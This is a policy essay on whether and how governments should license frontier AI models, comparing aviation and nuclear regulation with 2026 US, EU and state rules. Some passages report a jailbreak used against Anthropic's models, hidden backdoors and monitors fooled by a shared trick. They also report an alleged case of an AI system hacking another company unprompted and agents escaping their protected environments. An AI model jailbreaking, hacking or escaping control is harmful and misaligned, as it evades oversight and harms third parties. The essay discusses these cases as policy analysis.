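DO-178 does not require an estimate of how often the finished software will fail, on the grounds that no available method gives a trustworthy one. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators demand an extremely low probability of failure but accept insufficient evidence because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement.

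A second approach is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report a British nuclear guideline that barred safety cases from assuming critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, since 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would establish it with 95% confidence.

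An aircraft maker can also cite the good operating record of a similar system if it identifies the differences and explains why the record still applies. This favours designs that change in small steps.

Airliners are very safe, so the combination evidently works well, but how much each practice contributes is much less certain. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back over almost twenty years and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more reliable. Even if a method has produced ten ultra-reliable programs in ten attempts, their 1993 formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next attempt will fall short, if nothing else is known about the method. The process also depends on the maker judging correctly how dangerous each failure would be, which Boeing did not do for the 737 MAX.

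Process assurance would be weaker still for a frontier model. A developer can document and review how it trained the model, but it can't trace billions of parameters to written requirements. Testers also can't vary the conditions of each decision one at a time, because the model's behaviour doesn't come from a list of decisions. Operating history helps less when each new model is built to do things the last one couldn't.

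### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's study for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, developers must demonstrate that they meet it, and outside bodies inspect them repeatedly. Özcan found that AI developers mostly governed themselves, watching for loosely defined warning signs that might lead to loosely defined action. The comparison is a good argument for letting governments decide how much risk is acceptable, but a weaker one for making a numerical limit decisive, because the NRC declined to do that even for reactors.

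A legislature could derive a threshold as the Concorde officials did. If it accepted a total chance of AI catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 per year, and there were ten frontier models with ten possible routes to catastrophe each, the limit for each route on each model would be 1 in a million per year. Aircraft engineers can list an aircraft's systems and work through the ways they fail, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. Agreeing on the starting total would be just as hard. If the Dutch formula for reactor accidents were extended to a disaster that killed a million people, the limit would be 1 in a million billion per year, and no evidence could show that a model met it.

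Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more modest use of such numbers. Companies would use a risk threshold to work out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. They could base decisions more directly on risk estimates if those estimates became more reliable.

Researchers have begun to build the risk models that this would require. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, made the estimates from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. A simulation then combined the estimates and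 carried their uncertainty through to the result.

A much simpler model shows how this could affect a licence. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and an AI model's help would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The AI model adds 2 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. If the regulator allows it to add only 1 in 10,000, the developer needs safeguards that remove 95% of the extra risk. If 100 groups try, the safeguards have to remove 99.5%.

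The best argument for numerical thresholds is that they force people to reason explicitly. A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster whether or not it writes one down. When the reasoning is in numbers, a critic can dispute the ten groups or the 95% and see how much the answer changes, which is impossible if the company says only that the risk is low. The NRC's advisory committee made a similar argument in 1987. It acknowledged that nobody could calculate reactor risks precisely, but expected the agency to make more consistent decisions with estimates than without them. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of probabilities that they sometimes reveal how little ground there is for confidence.

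The main objection is that the inputs are mostly expert guesses. Nuclear engineers have records of thousands of pump starts, but nobody has comparable records of attempts to build weapons with a frontier model. Two reasonable experts could differ tenfold on how many groups would try, and a developer that wants a licence has an incentive to prefer the lower estimate. Some safety engineers oppose using probabilities even for ordinary design faults, because they think the figures tempt people to deceive themselves.

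Doubt about a safety analysis can also matter far more than the risk figure it produces. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger who can't tell which kind a new model is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the 1 in 10 million figure would make almost no difference. A second argument, showing that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the original analysis is wrong, would help much more, reducing the passenger's risk to about 1 in 100,000. Long operation without surprises would lower it further. It is hard to see how a frontier developer could justify less than 10% doubt about its own risk model, so a regulator should put more weight on the backup argument than on the developer's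 main risk estimate.

Two of the older rules can be applied without a trustworthy estimate of the total risk. Under ALARP, a developer would have to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard even if its model already met the numerical limit. Under the single-failure rule, the regulator would refuse a licence if the failure of any one safeguard could lead to catastrophe. If the developer used a copy of the model to monitor the model, the regulator would count the two as one safeguard unless the developer showed that they fail independently, because a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

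## What governments now accept from frontier AI developers

Neither the United States nor the European Union has set a numerical limit on the risk from a frontier model. Most of the rules in force require developers to write down and explain their own criterion for acceptable risk, and to report serious incidents. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, without publishing the criterion it applied.

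| | Who decides on release | Main evidence | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The developer on paper, but the government has intervened | Government tests before release | Unpublished |
| European Union | The developer, though the Commission can step in | A report to the Commission on each model | The developer's own, which it must justify |
| California, New York, Illinois | The developer | Published frameworks and incident reports | The developer's own |

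### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level.

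The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and repair their weaknesses first.

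The benchmark only determines which models the government examines. The order does not specify what a developer must show about a covered model before releasing it to the public. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered. The FDA also has 30 days to consider a first trial in humans, but it can forbid the trial. The order gives the government no such power, and it expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

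In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal policy has moved away from AI safety, meaning making models behave as people intend, and towards security against attackers.

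### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

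The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak.

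Anthropic and the government may have disagreed about the facts, the standard or both. Anthropic argued that, with its safeguards, Fable was about as risky as models already in use. It also said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. If Anthropic described the finding correctly, the government was in effect requiring safeguards that nobody could find any way past, a standard no current model could meet. Anthropic warned that this standard would halt almost all new releases. But Anthropic had a strong interest in presenting the finding as minor, and the government may have known of something worse. Outsiders could not judge, because the government did not publish its order or its reasons.

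A company that the FDA turns down at least receives a list of deficiencies to correct. The Commerce Department probably issued the Anthropic order under a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department regularly sends private letters under this law telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

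Both models returned on July 1. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company had planned to open it to everyone but said it limited the release at the government's request. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that government officials approved the early users one by one. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

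The White House announced in early August that it had completed the voluntary framework required by the executive order. It would not disclose the framework's contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4, officials reviewed it privately with more than ten AI companies. 高 reports that it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and that the administration told the companies it would not for now test open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

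The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. It objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, and which customers get them early, without any law passed for the purpose (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did this despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

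The government's list of the withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The earliest message dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release, so officials were already clearing customers five weeks before they finished the framework. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

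There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the questions in a hacking benchmark, they could train their models to score low on it, and attackers might use published results to choose which model to steal. But the government could keep the questions and results secret and still publish the level of capability that concerns it and the safeguards it expects at that level. Without those, a developer can't tell in advance what it has to show, and nobody else can check whether officials treat rival companies alike. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered and who had access to the framework among the things the public did not know.

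### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps call the result "de facto licensing". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the executive order had in effect created an involuntary system of approval before release, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A developer that refused the voluntary review would risk facing the power that the Commerce Department had just used against Anthropic.

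The administration describes the framework as voluntary cooperation with industry. In September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, promising independent audits, internal controls on what models can do, and a board committee to review them. Nobody announced any means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

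OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed to its release. The administration can fairly say that OpenAI agreed to its request, that the order imposes no penalty on a company that stays out, and that export controls are an older and separate power. But for that model, it is hard to see what a formal licence would have added to the government's control. A licensing law would mostly add protection for everyone else, such as a published criterion, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it may even have been right to restrict Mythos. The Center wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when a president restricts a model, because it worries that he could otherwise favour a company in which his family has invested, or give one political party early access before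 an election.

### The European Union: justify your own criterion

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much.

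The voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. A company that signs it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the company must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. It must explain why it considers a given tier acceptable, with or without certain safeguards, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It commits to going ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

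Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 simulated break-ins and starts its second tier at 50 successes. A new model succeeds in 44. Users with better tools than the testers had might add another 10 successes, for a total of 54. A developer with a margin of 10 would therefore treat the model as second-tier and apply the stronger safeguards, while a developer with a margin of 5 would not. Either choice could comply with the code if the developer justified it.

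By the time the model goes on the market, the company normally has to send the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasoning and test results. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline is 2 days for a cyberattack that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

This resembles the EU's approach to driverless vehicles, where the maker also chooses its own criterion and defends it to the authorities. But a vehicle maker can't sell anything until an authority accepts that defence, while an AI developer only has to file its report before releasing the model.

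The Commission's powers to intervene afterwards took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have not signed the code are subject to the same powers and must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

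The threat of intervention gives some force to the duty to justify, because a company that writes an absurd criterion may have to defend it to an official with access to the model. The strength of that threat depends on the Commission's own expertise. Because the law sets no limit, an official who thinks that 50 break-ins out of 100 is too lenient has to show why.

### California, New York and Illinois: publish and report

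California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

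When the company releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

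New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been an acceptance criterion, though a vague one, and a court could have disagreed with a developer about whether its model met it. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text with California's approach and removed the prohibition. Legislation in Illinois also combines a published framework with incident reports.

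OpenAI encourages this convergence. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants the three states to pass similar laws so that Congress can later adopt them as the national rule, according to 高. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override the states' rules with weaker ones.

### Evidence first, standards later

The best argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows where to set a fixed standard. A legislature that set a pass mark today would have to choose a test and a score with almost no evidence connecting either to harm. Disclosure can supply that evidence. Suppose five developers publish their models' scores on the same hacking test and report 30 serious incidents over two years. If 27 involved models that scored above 60%, the legislature would have some reason to draw a line there, after adjusting for how heavily people used each model. If the incidents were spread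 evenly over high and low scores, the test would be useless as a criterion, and a law that had already adopted it would have blocked some harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

Carpenter and Ezell recommend the same order, which drug regulation roughly followed. In the meantime, published frameworks let critics compare companies' thresholds, and in California they make voluntary promises enforceable by the state.

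California's law lets developers set their own danger thresholds. The maker of the retinal program IDx-DR also chose its own thresholds, but the FDA could have rejected them. California has no such power. A developer can comply fully with a framework that covers every required subject but sets the danger threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because the state can fine a company for breaking a strict framework but not for following a lax one.

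A developer can also change the standard it has to meet. California lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. If several companies reserved that right, one careless release could lower the standard across the industry without anybody breaking a law.

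Defenders of disclosure can answer that the public would see this happening, and that embarrassment and the threat of stricter laws would restrain the companies. The EU's duty to justify is a better answer because it gives someone outside the company the job of challenging its reasoning. Neither disclosure nor the duty to justify does much about a harm so large that the first incident report would come too late to be useful.

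### Bills in Congress

The main federal bills would build on disclosure. A draft Great American AI Act, circulated in June, would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and all frontier developers to report critical incidents to the director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director would also license private organisations to audit developers. The government would not license the models themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests that companies would not set the standard entirely themselves.

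In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a framework must cover decisions about internal use as well as release, and must meet minimum requirements in the bill. If those requirements are demanding enough, developers could no longer set their own pass mark. The bill would also set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, to prevent what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls a patchwork of state regulations. That standard would strengthen the rules in California and New York if it is strict, but could undo them if it is weak.

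Other proposals are narrower. *The Once and Future Fable 5* mentions Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would cover models based on their capabilities. Capabilities are harder to define than training compute, but more directly related to the danger. The Congressional Research Service also lists a 2025 civil rights bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

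The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

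## Refusing licences until evidence is stronger, or not licensing models at all

Current rules let developers release models while governments are still gathering evidence about them, and most of the bills in Congress would too. Some critics find this far too permissive when a mistake could be irreversible, and would make developers show that a model is safe before they go ahead. Others think models are the wrong thing to license, because the danger depends more on how companies behave, how people use AI and how well society can defend itself.

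### The precautionary argument

Governments often regulate a technology only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the FAA, which the United States created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that a late response could be fatal with an AI system more intelligent than people, because society may not recover. They would allow a release only when the government can assure the public that the model is safe.

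The argument for waiting is that a regulator can reverse its refusal of a safe model the next year, but may be unable to undo the harm from licensing a catastrophic one. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, so a year's delay is worthwhile if research in that year would cut the risk by more than a tenth. If the research achieves nothing, the delay loses 10,000 lives without reducing the risk.

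Like drug and aircraft regulation, this position puts the burden of proof on the maker, but it demands stronger evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone are not enough above some level of risk or capability. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that testers would find almost impossible to detect.

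### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee with three components. The first, a world model, is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For a system that controls insulin pumps, the world model would have to predict how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar. People are hard to predict, so the model could allow for a patient eating at any time of day, and the guarantee would have to hold whenever the patient ate.

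The second component, a safety specification, defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below 1 in a million per day. Ideally, the public would help decide that figure. The third, a verifier, checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a formal proof or only an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

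All three are much harder to build for a chatbot. A rule against harmful advice would need a precise definition of harm, which people disagree about, and a world model detailed enough to predict what happens when somebody follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every context).

Even a perfect proof is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose that the proof covers n steps and that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The guarantee then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

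(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Keeping the total risk below 1 in a million over 10,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 10 billion. As with aircraft software, testing could not establish a rate that low.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. But the AI's own model might be impossible for people to audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict in models of human behaviour.

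The programme is still at the research stage. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that these techniques could not yet provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Britain's research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, funds teams to develop the techniques (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

Some theorists doubt that AI safety can be fully proven. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a verifier can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that applies to any sound verification system, however much computing power it has.

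These results don't rule out proofs about simpler, fixed software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends such proofs for the infrastructure around AI models and predicts that AI coding agents will make them cheaper. A regulator could therefore ask for proof that the software isolating a model during tests meets its specification, long before anyone can prove much about the model itself.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

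On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would be close to a general refusal of licences.

No statute requires a licence for a frontier model, so the plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call it unlawful to build AI that improves itself or that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

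Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a roughly 25% chance the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems.

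Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 13. A lawsuit is an awkward way to get a precautionary rule, because the plaintiffs must show that the companies are breaking the law, whereas a licence applicant must show that its product is acceptable. A judge who granted the order would also have to decide, without a regulator's technical staff, what evidence would be enough to lift it.

Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the motion was still pending in November, but that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

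Companies that agree to slow down together take a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow development. This risk gives precautionists a reason to want a government to make the decision.

### The price of refusal

No established regulator demands proof of safety, even for drugs or reactors. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that they would accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, much like the one the FAA sets for an airliner. But for software, even the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead. A regulator that required a quantitative guarantee for frontier models would, for now, be banning them.

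Supporters of refusal may be content with that. After a crash, aviation authorities can ground the aircraft, learn what failed, and correct the design. Supporters doubt that anyone could learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way.

A ban would still have drawbacks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that preserving the status quo can hold back progress, and cite public resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Operators of critical infrastructure also use frontier models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so withholding those models could help attackers who have other tools. And a refusal binds only the developers the regulator can reach. If less careful developers elsewhere carry on, the world may lose the benefits of the refused models without becoming safer.

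### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, July 2025) argues that a law should apply to large AI developers and not to particular models or uses. It starts from the difficulty of deciding which models to cover. Legislators usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training, but OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does better on many tasks if it computes for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a vetoed California bill.

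Training is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether it includes using one model to generate data for the next, restarting a failed run, or having an AI system design a more efficient successor. Companies would favour whichever definition kept them under the threshold. A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

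Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare such a company to a bank, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers that no single model presents. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. Two of the company's models could be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has that knowledge. The company would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to raise the risk substantially, so nobody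 would have to decide whether an update had produced a new model.

The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would require disclosure. Stricter versions would add independent auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with continuous inspection and operating licences. A government could therefore license the developer without approving each model.

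Developers might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They are less confident about cheap models. A model that helps design a pathogen would escape the rules if a company could build it for $50 million. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

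### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues put that kind of protection at the centre of their policy, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If ten models could help someone break into a water company and a regulator keeps nine off the market, the attacker can still use the tenth. But if the company repairs the weakness that the attack relies on, the attack fails whichever model is used.

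Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than AI improves, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. The 2026 article gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. It calls for governments to ask how such institutions could work faster, without treating their current procedures as fixed.

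As evidence, they cite a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, but it is little help in judging the risk of sudden attacks. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from a new model, while a hacker can use the model the same day. Defences also take time to build, and Mark and Scher doubt that resilience is possible at all against a system more intelligent than people.

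### Sector regulators and liability

Opponents of licensing can point out that much of the necessary law already exists. Identity fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and medical and transport regulators know how to recognise harm in their fields. The FDA evaluates a finished medical device and does not separately approve the language model inside it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see two weaknesses in regulating the uses of AI. A hospital or bank can seldom detect a tendency to deceive that arose when the developer trained the model. Rules about uses can also apply very widely. Under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

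Liability could cover uses that have no regulator of their own. If developers must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find the right safeguards themselves. American courts already expect companies to take reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan differ on whether new regulation should replace that duty or build on it.

Liability works best when the developer can pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A developer that expects to pay in full should be willing to spend up to $10 million a year to remove the risk. Now suppose the damage would be $1 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million a year to prevent it, because it can't lose more than it has.

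Compulsory insurance could close this gap if insurers were able to pay. But Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. cite Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Free-speech law may limit liability too. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) discusses a Minnesota law that holds companies strictly liable for "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. A federal appeals court is reviewing the law, and its decision may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a court can hold it liable.

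### Licensing and free speech

A licensing requirement faces a more direct constitutional objection in the United States. If a model or its output is speech, requiring permission before release is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment allows only in narrow circumstances.

Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A district court agreed with him that software can be speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights look more like the second kind, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Bernstein's case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent.

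The case for First Amendment protection is stronger for a model's answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that these answers are speech, not conduct, and that the government should not decide which answers an AI may give. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees the same problem in regulating the documents that set a model's values. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people use a model to write, without giving the model rights of its own.

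They nevertheless think a licensing scheme could survive if Congress authorises it and gives developers fair procedures. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building in First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that without clear limits, the government's power to punish AI companies threatens protected expression.

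Protections for speech could conflict with the precautionary position. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and bear the burden of proof. If judges applied that rule to AI models, a law that made developers prove safety would be hard to defend. The government would have a better chance if it refused licences only for what a model can do, such as hacking a power station, and never for opinions in its output.

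### Harm before any regulated use

Sector rules apply when someone uses a model, and liability applies after someone is harmed. Some harms may happen too early for either to prevent. Swenson reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked another AI company on its own. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. allege that hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and that the company did not find out for days. By that account, no bank, hospital or other regulated user was involved, so no sector supervisor could have stepped in.

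This objection is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because their rules would cover a developer's training, testing and internal use. They make the same point themselves when they argue against regulating uses. Resilience, in the form of better security at the victim, might also have helped. A licence that applied only to public release would have come too late, so the incident supports early control over developers more than approval of finished models.

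### What each position needs to be true

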